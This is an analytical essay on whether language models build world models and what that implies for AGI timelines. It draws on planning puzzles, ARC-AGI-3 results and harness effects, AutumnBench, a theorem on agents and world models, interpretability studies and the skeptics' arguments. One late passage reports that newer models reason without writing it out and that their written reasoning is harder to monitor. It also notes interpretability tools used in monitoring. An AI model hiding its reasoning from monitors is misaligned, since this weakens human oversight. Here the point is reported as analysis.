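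Targeted training could explain some of the gains. Puzzles such as Blocksworld are easy to generate and check automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning well. Developers also don't publish everything they train on. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large gain to training on problems that require reasoning. Utsho and colleagues found that gains in one family of puzzles didn't carry over to others. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on school problems with one added clause, it improved slightly on those problems but got worse on problems with two added clauses.

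But narrow practice on familiar puzzles doesn't explain all the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved newly generated tasks with random names, in domains it didn't recognize, nearly as often as the ordinary versions. Training on planning in general might still have prepared it for these tasks, because they were a known kind of problem in disguise.

The gains are therefore compatible with Thane Ruthenis's expectation that reinforcement learning would help mainly where a program can check the answers. We can't use better scores on Blocksworld to test that expectation, because a program can check every plan in it.

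## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

The planning problems gave the model every rule and the goal, even when they used random strings for names. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, provide neither. A model has to make moves, see what changes, and figure out how the game works and what counts as winning.

Success at learning an unfamiliar environment's rules provides a different kind of evidence from a successful probe. A probe detects what training has already put into a model, so it can't distinguish a model that is good at learning how a new domain works from one that has absorbed a lot of text about an old one. Stored knowledge still helps a little in an unfamiliar game, since any language model has been trained on text about mazes, but the model has to learn most of how the game works while it plays.

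### Why Chollet wanted new tasks

The series goes back to François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarizes its argument that a program can become superhuman at Go through shortcuts such as memorization, and that skill gained this way reveals little about how the program would handle anything else. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, using tasks that it hasn't practiced and that depend only on what nearly everyone knows, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

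His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to infer the transformation and apply it to another grid. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with systems that kept training during the test. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made large gains that larger models without written reasoning had not, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models from autumn 2026 at 98.5%.

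ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. In mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 solved 8.6% of them and o3 solved 6.5%, according to ARC Prize. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November.

Chollet's argument only works if the puzzles are new to the system, and by then they probably weren't very new. Models receive each grid as an array of numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code, although nobody had given it that code. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that little was left to work out.

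*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A network that small is unlikely to have general intelligence, so this result also suggests that special preparation can raise scores considerably.

### A game without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

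The game tu93 is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a setup that let the model write and run code:

1. It began with navigation and wrote a program to solve the maze.
2. It wrote a second program that added the rules of combat.
3. It wrote a third to model the patrols.
4. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

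Together, these programs amount to a world model outside the network, in code readable without a probe. When Astra had no code tools, it invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game, it labeled mechanisms by color number and listed the order in which to extend or retract them.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, then

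level score = (h/a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize stops it at five times as many, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last is worth 6/21.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished it. The median attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes.

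The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished every level of each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

No frontier model reached 1% when the benchmark launched. Eight months later, a frontier model had a perfect score on one of ARC Prize's two setups.

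| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026); Faisal gives 81.2%. ARC Prize doesn't specify the setup behind the model's 97.7%, but that score is so far above the standard one that it presumably came from the adapted setup.

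The setups differ in what the model retains. Both use a *harness*, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its moves. The standard harness that OpenAI examined in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of past moves and brief notes, but deleted the oldest part once the text passed 175,000 characters. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Neither change gives the model any information about the games.

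According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that treating every provider alike makes comparisons fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed while deciding for itself what to write down. Equal treatment makes the standard scores the better guide to which company's model is ahead. But the adapted scores seem more relevant to whether present methods can produce a system that learns unfamiliar rules. Human testers could remember why they had made a move, and OpenAI uses the same two memory settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

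Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. On the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning, including none.

Much of the publicity compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Astra scored only 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. The rise on that software, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in two months, is still very large. Better memory also can't explain all of the rise to 99.9%. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two memory settings, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to just 38.3%, even though those games are easier than the unpublished ones on which Astra scored 99.9%.

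### AutumnBench

A player can win a game while misunderstanding parts of it that don't affect the result. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this called WorldTest. The model first explores a small world with no goal or reward and unlimited restarts. It is then given a task that depends on how that world works. This comes closer than a game score to testing whether knowledge carries over, because the model has to use the same exploration to answer different kinds of question.

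Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 grid worlds, with simulations of plant growth among them, and three tasks for each:

- predict the hidden part of a scene, choosing from six options,
- notice when one of the world's rules has changed,
- plan a series of moves that produces a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was close to perfect and higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of task.

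That comparison favors the humans. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, while each model had a single attempt. On a problem that people either solve or don't, the humans get full marks if at least five of the 20 solve it.

The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. People spent about an eighth of their distinct actions on restarting the world and another eighth on waiting to see what would happen. No model spent more than 7% on the two combined, and Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After restarting, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as they would if they wanted to change one thing at a time. Models did this much less. They also often kept using a rule they had learned even after the test contradicted it.

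Warrier and colleagues found that more expensive models did better in only 25 of the worlds, and they took this as a sign of limits that scaling won't remove. But they compared five models from four companies, not one model at several sizes. All five date from 2025, before the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the results are poor evidence about current models.

### Language models as simulators

Someone who has learned an environment's rules should be able to simulate it. Zhu explains why next-token prediction might teach a language model to do this. Take a written record of a text adventure, in which the player tries to open a chest and the game replies that it is locked. Depending on where the model is in the record, predicting the next words means estimating one of two things:

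P(next action | history)

P(next observation | history, action)

The first is a player and the second is a simulator of the game. Ordinary text also describes many actions and their consequences, so training on it gives some practice at both. The models in the World Agent experiment still had trouble with cause and effect, so this training doesn't guarantee a reliable simulator.

A model can write a simulator in code instead of simulating the world in words. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema around this idea. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes a program for how each action changes them, and checks its predictions against the record of play so far. If the predictions are wrong, it revises the program. It then uses the program to plan its moves before trying them in the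 game. A correct program stays accurate however many moves ahead the model plans, whereas a simulation in words can pick up a new mistake at every step.

### What else could explain the gains

Developers may have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic didn't explain how Opus 5 reached 30%, and The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons. The scores fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in setup or a real difference in the ability to learn by acting might also account for some of that gap.

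The foundation tried to guard against such training. The unpublished games have little overlap with the public ones, and the foundation checked whether one short program could solve two different games, which would suggest that they were too alike. These measures prevent a model from succeeding by memorizing the public games, but not by practicing on thousands of other invented ones. Success after such practice would be evidence of general ability if the practice made the model good at learning new environments in general, but not if it only made the model good at colored grids with hidden goals.

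The best control would be to test a model in new environments that other designers made, in a different format, after the model finished training. AutumnBench would be a partial check on late-2026 models. Its questions are different, but its worlds are also grids.

Heavy search is a less plausible explanation, because Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong. Search did work to some extent before the launch, when a small network that predicted which moves would change the screen won a preview competition with a score of 12.58%.

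The score doesn't count reasoning, so Astra may have searched through imagined moves. But that search would help only if Astra could predict what the moves would do, which is the ability in question. Limiting computation as well as moves would show how much searching was necessary. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

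Tailored software can greatly raise a model's score. With a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues' 99%, achieved with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, also came from the public games. They used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80% and kept the better result. Scores like these partly reflect the skill of the people who designed the harness.

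To exclude this explanation, researchers should finalize the software before they see any of the test games. The standard setup already does roughly that, and models reached 70% to 80% on it. The 2026 competition also came close to meeting this condition. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% on games that no competitor had seen, using a system that runs offline. According to ARC Prize, an earlier entry from the same team had a small open model write and run Python. So tailored software can work on new games within the ARC-AGI-3 format, which ARC Prize's tests in March had given reason to doubt.

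These games are all short and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. A model retains what it learns in a game through its notes and earlier reasoning, without changing its weights, so the scores don't settle the dispute about continual learning. No game requires an idea that its designers didn't already have. The foundation wants its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, to test that kind of invention and plans to release it in early 2027.

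## What finding a world model adds once abilities are known

By late 2026, anyone could see frontier models work out the rules of unfamiliar games and solve newly invented planning problems. Some people still take a map or a game board found inside a model as a further sign that AGI is close. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Language models represent the world.
2. So they do more than repeat surface patterns.
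3. Their representations improve as models get bigger.
4. So no basic obstacle separates present methods from AGI.
5. So AGI is near.

Different people hold different steps, and one of the best-known supporters of the early steps rejects the fourth.

### From representations to dates

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, defended the first two steps in a 2023 interview with Patel, arguing that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said much the same on American television that year. But the argument depends on how good the predictions have to be. The smallest Othello network usually chose legal moves without seeming to use its internal board.

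Beckmann and Queloz defend the second step with evidence from inside networks, including *grokking*, in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls when this happens, which suggests that a compact rule has replaced many memorized cases. A program that only counted words would be unlikely to do this. However, Beckmann and Queloz stress that a single model can use general principles for one task and shallow correlations for another. So even if the second step holds for a model in general, it may not hold for the task a forecast depends on.

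Gurnee and Tegmark's map scores support the third step, but they also show how slow such improvement can be. With ten times as many weights, the share of variation in world coordinates that the probe couldn't explain fell from 11.9% to 8.9%. At that rate, reaching 1% would take another seven or eight tenfold increases in model size. No AGI forecast depends on coordinates, but a forecaster who relies on scale needs to know how fast the relevant ability improves.

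*From Tokens to States* comes close to the fourth step. It describes a continuous path from next-token prediction to the systems LeCun wants, which predict how an action will change the state of the world. Developers train models to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then the model's own next internal state. These stages can all use ordinary text, but the last stage needs recordings of actions and their results. The paper estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. It also says the last stage may need a new basic design, as important as the transformer was for text. Such a design would be a fundamentally new idea, so the paper's argument for continuity does not rule out the new-idea hypothesis.

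Sutskever didn't accept the fourth step in 2023 either. He expected the approach to go very far, but thought AGI would quite likely take a somewhat different form, probably one that combined existing ideas. In a second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. Someone can consistently believe both that models understand a great deal and that they learn too poorly from what they see.

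The fifth step needs a separate argument about speed, because even if nothing fundamental is missing, the date of AGI depends on computing power, data and how much AI speeds up research.

### Removing one obstacle out of several

The jump to "no basic obstacle remains" is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a forecaster believes that present methods must overcome five independent obstacles to reach AGI: representing the world, planning over long periods, learning on the job, working reliably and inventing new concepts. If all five are equally hard and the current-approach hypothesis has a probability of 0.7, the chance of overcoming each one is

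0.7^(1/5) = 0.931

If forecasters learned for certain that models can represent the world, four obstacles would remain, and the probability that present methods suffice would rise to 0.931⁴, or about 0.75. The 65% forecast used earlier would rise by 2.6 points. A forecaster who thought representing the world was the only obstacle would become certain that present methods suffice and would add 15 points. One who was already 99% sure that models could represent the world would add at most 0.4 points.

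So two people can accept the same experiment and reasonably change their forecasts by very different amounts. The third forecaster's position is the most common-sense one today, because it's hard to see how current models could do what they do without representing anything, and for some kinds of ability there is a proof that they couldn't.

### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues goals in a simple environment. For every state and action, the environment has a probability of moving to each possible next state. The paper calls any good approximation to this full set of probabilities a world model. Such a model covers how the environment changes as well as its current state, unlike the boards that probes found in Othello-GPT, which show only the current state.

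The agent's goals can be sequences, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent meets a *regret bound* if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the allowed shortfall. If δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can then use the agent's choices alone to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

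|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The maximum error shrinks as the agent gets better or handles deeper goals.

The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the observer doesn't know this. She gives the agent a goal that involves pressing the button ten times. The agent succeeds if it first steps left and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first steps right and the door opens more than k times. Its first step reveals which outcome it is betting on.

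| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates 7/10. She can also infer from the switch that the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. An agent with a δ of 0.5 might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, giving estimates from 0.6 to 0.8. More presses reduce the error, which is at most about 0.02 with 1,000 presses, even for this worse agent.

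An agent that bets this well on enough such goals must have information about the probabilities somewhere inside it, and we can conclude this without finding where a probability is stored.

### What the theorem leaves out

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of them, and the probabilities never change. The agent can also get from any state to any other, which the betting method needs because the agent has to return to the same state and repeat the same action many times. If pressing the button destroyed the door, there would be only one trial, and if the probability of it opening changed over time, the number of openings wouldn't measure any single value.

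In most real settings, part of the state is hidden. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden part to be equally flexible. This limits how directly the theorem applies to language models, which usually receive only a partial description of a situation.

The theorem also requires goals that take more than one step. A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices put no limits on what the probabilities could be, because it only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

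The theorem may not cover rare events either. If the door opened only once in 1,000 presses, a perfect agent tested on 100 presses would step left even when k is 0, because the door would probably not open. The observer would then estimate the probability of opening as zero, just as she would for a door that never opened. So a very capable agent can be ignorant of rare events.

Real agents rarely meet a regret bound, because they do well at most goals but fail some completely. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

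To adapt to a changed environment, an agent needs more knowledge than the theorem guarantees it has. Richens and his coauthor Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. Two environments can have the same transition probabilities but different causes, so an agent could pursue every goal perfectly in one of them without knowing which one it was in.

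The theorem's most important limit for the argument about timelines is that it shows only that ability implies a world model. The argument for short timelines needs the converse, that a world model implies ability. An agent can know how its environment works and still plan badly. The random-walk taxi model had a good map of Manhattan but sometimes lost track of where the taxi was.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, and they see this as a reason to build world models into agents deliberately. But their proof applies to agents of any design, so it gives no reason to think that a language model can't learn a world model by itself.

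### Beliefs about what can't be seen

The theorem is about agents in a world they can see completely. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied networks that only predict, using sequences whose causes are hidden. (The residual stream is the list of numbers to which each layer adds its update.)

A made-up example shows what such a network has to work out. A diary records only whether the writer saw an umbrella each day. Umbrellas appear on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next 90% of the time. If rain and dry weather start out equally likely, seeing an umbrella raises the chance of rain to

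0.5(0.8) / (0.5(0.8) + 0.5(0.1)) = 0.89

The weather may change overnight, so the chance of rain the next day is 0.81. If the diary then records no umbrella, the chance falls to 0.49. These numbers are the reader's *belief state*, and they contain everything in the diary so far that helps predict the rest.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes like this one, then calculated what an ideal observer would believe after each sequence. A linear map could recover those beliefs from the networks' activations. In one process with three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and the points recovered from the network formed the same fractal as the ideal observer's.

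In another process, some beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these beliefs differently, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see it. Predicting the next token didn't require this, and a transformer can reread the earlier tokens at every step, so it doesn't have to store a complete belief for later use. In Othello, however, Vafa and colleagues found that when their model generalized from a few examples, it tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. A model may therefore hold distinctions in its activations that have little influence on how it learns a new task.

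Language is far more complicated than these processes, and nobody can calculate an ideal reader's beliefs about a novel. Still, good prediction and success at varied goals both make internal representations likely. People who think AGI needs a new idea can accept everything current models can do, so they should expect researchers to find such representations too. Once a model's abilities are known, then, finding the representations adds little further evidence about AGI timelines. This is a judgment rather than a consequence of the theorem, because language models don't meet its conditions exactly.

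### What internal evidence could still add

Looking inside a model can be more informative when it shows how the model succeeds, because that helps predict its performance on untested tasks. Llama uses the same mechanism to add months and hours as it does to add plain numbers, whereas many of Othello-GPT's rules apply only to particular squares. If researchers found that a coding agent fixed bugs by a general procedure rather than by thousands of narrow tricks, forecasters should expect it to work better on unfamiliar software.

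Suppose a general procedure lies behind such a success with probability 0.7 under the current-approach hypothesis and 0.4 under the new-idea hypothesis. Knowing for certain that the procedure was general would have a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and would raise the 65% forecast by 5.2 points. If researchers' methods gave the right answer only 70% of the time, the probabilities of hearing "general" would be

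- under the current-approach hypothesis, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58
- under the new-idea hypothesis, 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

The ratio would fall to 1.26 and the gain to 2.3 points.

Trying the agent on unfamiliar software would often answer the question with less work. Internal evidence is most useful when such a test is hard to trust or hard to run, for instance because the training data may have included similar tasks or because the task takes months.

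### How far current methods can tell

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict emotional scenes. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for testing many spots at once. If 10,000 spots each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will look meaningful.

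*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar false alarms in research on neural networks. Probes, and even analyses that intervene on activations, have produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights were random. The Othello and chess studies guarded against this by running the same probes on untrained networks. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go further and test every explanation against explicit alternatives. They also warn that the data may not single out one explanation. That matters here because a general procedure and a large collection of narrow rules can behave identically on every input anyone has tried.

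Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team did so in 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic toward work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic uses them in monitoring. The Anthropic team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

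A monitor can be useful even if it misses many cases, but forecasters must account for most of what produced a success to show that it rests *mainly* on general structure. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a better tool for reading the intermediate concepts a model uses as it reasons. Such a tool could show that a model used the concept of Texas to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not whether it would combine other facts in the same way.

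Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Evidence like Gemini's written simulation of block puzzles may therefore be harder to get from future models, which would make evidence from inside the models more valuable.

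Some researchers are much more optimistic about getting it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata blames much of the apparent tangle in an early image network on flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, researchers could trace a success to its mechanisms without first training a second network to untangle the neurons, though they would still have to work out how the neurons combine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a mostly favorable reply, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to the labs' unpublished designs, which matter most for a forecast.

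## The argument from missing world models to long timelines

Skeptics about language models argue in the other direction, from what the models seem to be missing to a late date for AGI. At its strongest, their argument has four steps:

1. An AGI has to predict the consequences of its actions, or it can't plan.
2. Language models lack a sound model for making such predictions.
3. More text, larger models and more reinforcement learning won't give them one.
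4. Researchers will take a long time to develop a replacement.

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and Richard Sutton have each defended parts of this argument, but they mean different things by a world model. Their writing gives the least support to the claim that a replacement will take a long time.

### What the skeptics think is missing

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It describes an agent that uses a predictive world model to compare plans before acting. The model would learn by joint embedding, predicting a compressed summary of the next video frame rather than every pixel. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared the paper to giving the basic principles of rockets without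 the details of how to build one.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build such models, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He made an exception for mathematics and software, but said that in every other field AI mostly replays what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

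Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defines a world model in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of a set of things, more like a database. A video game has one because it tracks where every character is and what they are carrying. Even an ant has one, which it uses to track its own position and walk straight home after wandering. Marcus objects that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores all its information about a given person.

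In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell borrows a scale of world models that Jacob Andreas of MIT illustrates with the solar system. A lookup table stores fixed answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show, for example, how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell compares the geographic information in word vectors to a map, and places language models' ability to follow the characters in a story nearer to an orrery. In 2025 she knew of little evidence that language models contained detailed causal simulators.

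Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the most basic objection. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, that they have no goal in the world, and that an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change their weights. Patel answered that models do notice mistakes and change their approach while working on a problem.

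| | What language models lack | What should come next | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Reliable predictions about the physical world | Networks trained to predict the results of actions | Gradual progress |
| Marcus | Explicit records that stay up to date | AI with such records, informed by cognitive science | No date in the 2025 essay |
| Mitchell | Abstract, causal models like people's | Perhaps tighter limits on machines, to force abstraction | Distrusts current predictions |
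| Sutton | Goals and learning from experience | Agents that never stop learning | "Within reach" |

### What counts as predicting consequences

Few people deny that an AGI must be able to predict what its actions will do. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports this for agents in simple environments, although it doesn't show what form the knowledge takes. Marcus doubts that knowing how likely each action is to lead to each state would be enough for AGI, but he calls this an intuition. The premise that AGI needs the explicit records he describes is much more doubtful, because neuroscientists can't point to a place in a human brain that stores everything the brain knows about a given person.

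Chess is Marcus's main example of language models lacking a world model. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a reader's game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four and six moves. Marcus concluded that language models never form a proper model of the board, and wrote that he knew of nobody who had extracted such a model from a network for a game more complicated than Othello.

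Karvonen had already found an internal model of the board in a chess network the year before, and shown that the network used it. So training a network to continue text can produce a working model of a chessboard, and o3's illegal moves must have some other cause, such as too little training on chess. Marcus is still right that the result isn't fully reliable. At 99.8% legal moves, Karvonen's network would make 40 legal moves in a row about 92% of the time, while an ordinary chess program would always do so.

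A frontier model can also write the kind of world model that Marcus wants. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote to play ARC-AGI-3 games were explicit records that anyone could inspect, and on Mitchell's scale they were simulators. If a model can build a simulator when a task requires one, whether its network already contains one hardly matters to a forecast. Unlike a grid game, though, a hospital ward or a negotiation is too complex to simulate with a short program.

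Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, assesses the evidence from inside networks more carefully. The first Othello study didn't impress her, because its non-linear probes might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. The later result with linear probes did impress her, and she and several collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. But the network's many local rules reminded her of Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions well without a simple underlying account. She suspects that people form abstract models partly because they can't remember thousands of special rules, and suggests that machines may need similar constraints.

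In 2025, she concluded that strong evidence didn't yet support claims that language models have abstract world models. She went further in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), where she wrote that whatever world models these systems have "are not like ours". One of her main examples is the school problem about undersized kiwis, but the newest model in that study was o1-preview, from 2024. Her essay is stronger evidence that AI's abilities are uneven than it is that the latest models share the weaknesses of 2024 models.

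### New results in mathematics and computer science

The taxi and orbit models were small networks, each trained on one kind of data. Their inconsistencies would be good evidence about AGI if larger models with more training shared them, but several results from autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general inability to make logical inferences.

The first concerns two famous problems. In 3SUM, a program must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to n², where n is the length of the list, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could have an exponent below 2. They also assumed that no method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network could have an exponent below 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, disproved both assumptions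 with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent by itself would save only about 1% of the time, so the result's importance is theoretical.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and explaining the proof.

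Some successes involved no new ideas. AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

These results count heavily against Marcus's claim that everything language models do is mimicry. They count much less against LeCun and Sutton, who both treat mathematics as an exception. Sutton argues that a mathematician can compute the consequences of each step, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. But this exception weakens their case for long timelines a lot if the forecast is about a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose work consists largely of mathematics, code and experiments on computers. Only the experiments require predicting results that can't simply be derived,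 and a computer can run many of them quickly.

### Can more training supply what is missing?

Alaswad and colleagues give the most detailed argument that more text won't help. Different situations can produce the same sentence. "The glass fell off the table" is true whether the glass shattered on tiles or bounced on a carpet, so a model that reads the sentence can't recover what happened. More text of the same kind may not remove the ambiguity. They also distinguish seeing from doing. Text can teach a model that storms follow a falling barometer, but an agent has to know that pushing the needle down won't cause a storm.

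This argument proves less than it seems to. Video is ambiguous too, since a camera shows only one side of an object, and Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that a world model trained only by watching can also mistake correlation for cause. Current models also learn from the consequences of their actions within a computer, not only from reading. A coding agent changes a program, runs it, and checks whether the change worked, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the tests pass.

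Sutton would say that computers are too small a world. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and Javed, his former student, discuss his "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can train the agent on everything in advance. A new employee has to learn what the company's particular customers want, and so would an AI. This is the same dispute as the one about continual learning, and letting models take notes has only partly resolved it.

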